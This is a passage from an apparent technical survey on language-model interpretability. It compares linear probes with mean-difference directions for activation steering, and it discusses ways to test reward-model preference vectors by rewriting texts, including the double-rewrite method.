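Sadeghi and Becker's simplest explanation is that behaviour responds only to the part of a push along the mean difference. At a penalty of 1, the cosine similarity between the direction and the mean difference is only 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allows a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. Multiplying the cosine by the extra strength gives the predicted effects in the table. Across the 14 directions, predicted and measured effects correlate at 0.91 to 1.00, so the explanation mostly matches the shape of the curve.

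It is less accurate about the size of the effects. For truthfulness in LLaMA, it predicts nearly twice the measured effect at a penalty of 1. For Gemma, its predictions are always too low. Much of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions that neither detect the concept nor change behaviour, which lowers its cosine with every other direction. For sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, the measured effects at a penalty of 100 are 1.29 and 1.51, compared with predictions of 1.12 and 1.19, so some of the push at right angles to the mean difference must also steer the model.

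The sentiment results depend on which texts the probe reads. In the main test, the probe read up to 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the unfinished sentence. The best sentiment probes steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better. When the probe read the steering prompts themselves, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

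With matched texts, the direction at a penalty of 1 also steered sentiment much less, with 22–54% of the mean difference's effect. But this penalty no longer gave the best probe in any of the three models, so these figures understate how strongly the best probe steers. Gemma's 1.30 for truthfulness is also misleading, because it mostly reflects a much weaker mean difference.

The finding that prediction and steering peak in different places is more robust. It held with matched texts and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. It was less clear for a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer to a factual question. Steering towards "unknown" along the mean difference raised the share of questions the models declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points, among questions on which they had given inconsistent wrong answers. The best probe did worse than the mean difference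 in LLaMA and about as well in Qwen and Gemma.

Sadeghi and Becker also moved truthfulness and sentiment directions from one model to another using linear maps fitted to unrelated text. Probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUC, while mean differences kept 44–93% of their steering effect. Directions for detecting a concept may therefore transfer better between models than directions for steering it. But AUC changes little near its maximum, which makes the probes appear to transfer better than they do, and nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by criteria set in advance.

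Other studies find a similar gap. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared ways of making Llama-3.1-70B use tools less. Steering with a probe that had a perfect AUC of 1.000 left average tool use at 1.235, while steering with the mean difference lowered it to 0.235. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. The restricted probes steered much better, often about as well as mean differences, and detected concepts nearly as well as before.

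A model may use a direction even when steering along it has little effect. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), steering along a direction failed to correct a model's medical errors, but erasing that direction lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points.

### Editing the text and asking again

The accuracy of a preference vector w on held-out pairs doesn't show that changing a text, or a model's activations, along w would change the choice. Researchers can test this for activations by steering, but not for text embeddings, because the person or model making the choice reads the text and not its embedding. Adding w to the embedding changes only the predicted score, and there may be no text with the resulting embedding. The equivalent test for text is to edit it and collect new choices.

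The dot product of the vector w with the change in the embedding predicts the log-odds that an edited version wins (section 1). In section 2's second example, politeness had a weight of 0.67, so a reply one unit politer and equally long should beat the original 66% of the time. If it wins only half the time, the weight probably reflected something that tends to accompany politeness, such as careful advice. One could test the whole vector by making many kinds of edits and comparing the predicted log-odds with the observed ones.

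Changing only one thing in a text is difficult. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls perfect edits of this kind intractable and approximates them with a language model's rewrites. Such rewrites often change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when they asked it to change only a text's sentiment.

Their solution is to rewrite twice. Suppose politeness adds 0.2 to a reward model's score and fixing typos adds 0.5. If a language model makes a blunt reply polite and also fixes its typos, the score rises by 0.7. If it then makes the reply blunt again but leaves the typos fixed, the score falls by 0.2. Comparing the two rewrites isolates the effect of politeness because neither has typos. The same comparison works with human judges, who would choose between the two rewrites without seeing the original.

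Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right average effect if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score is simply added to that of the intended change. Politeness may violate the first condition, because making a reply politer tends to lengthen it and making it blunter tends to shorten it. An experimenter would then have to hold length fixed separately.

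It is also worth checking that the rewrites make the intended change. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had language models rate rewrites from 1 to 10. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, rewrites produced by a plain request scored 9.38 for adding a feature but 7.97 for removing one. The paper's method raised the removal score to 9.32. Language models may overlook some unintended changes, so people should check at least a sample of the rewrites.

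When a language model makes the choices, researchers can both edit the texts and steer the activations. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading a direction and steering with it together make a stronger test than either alone. Editing adds evidence about ordinary inputs, since steering can produce activations that no prompt would. But a successful edit shows only that the change in the text affects the model's choice, and the model may respond to that change through directions other than w.
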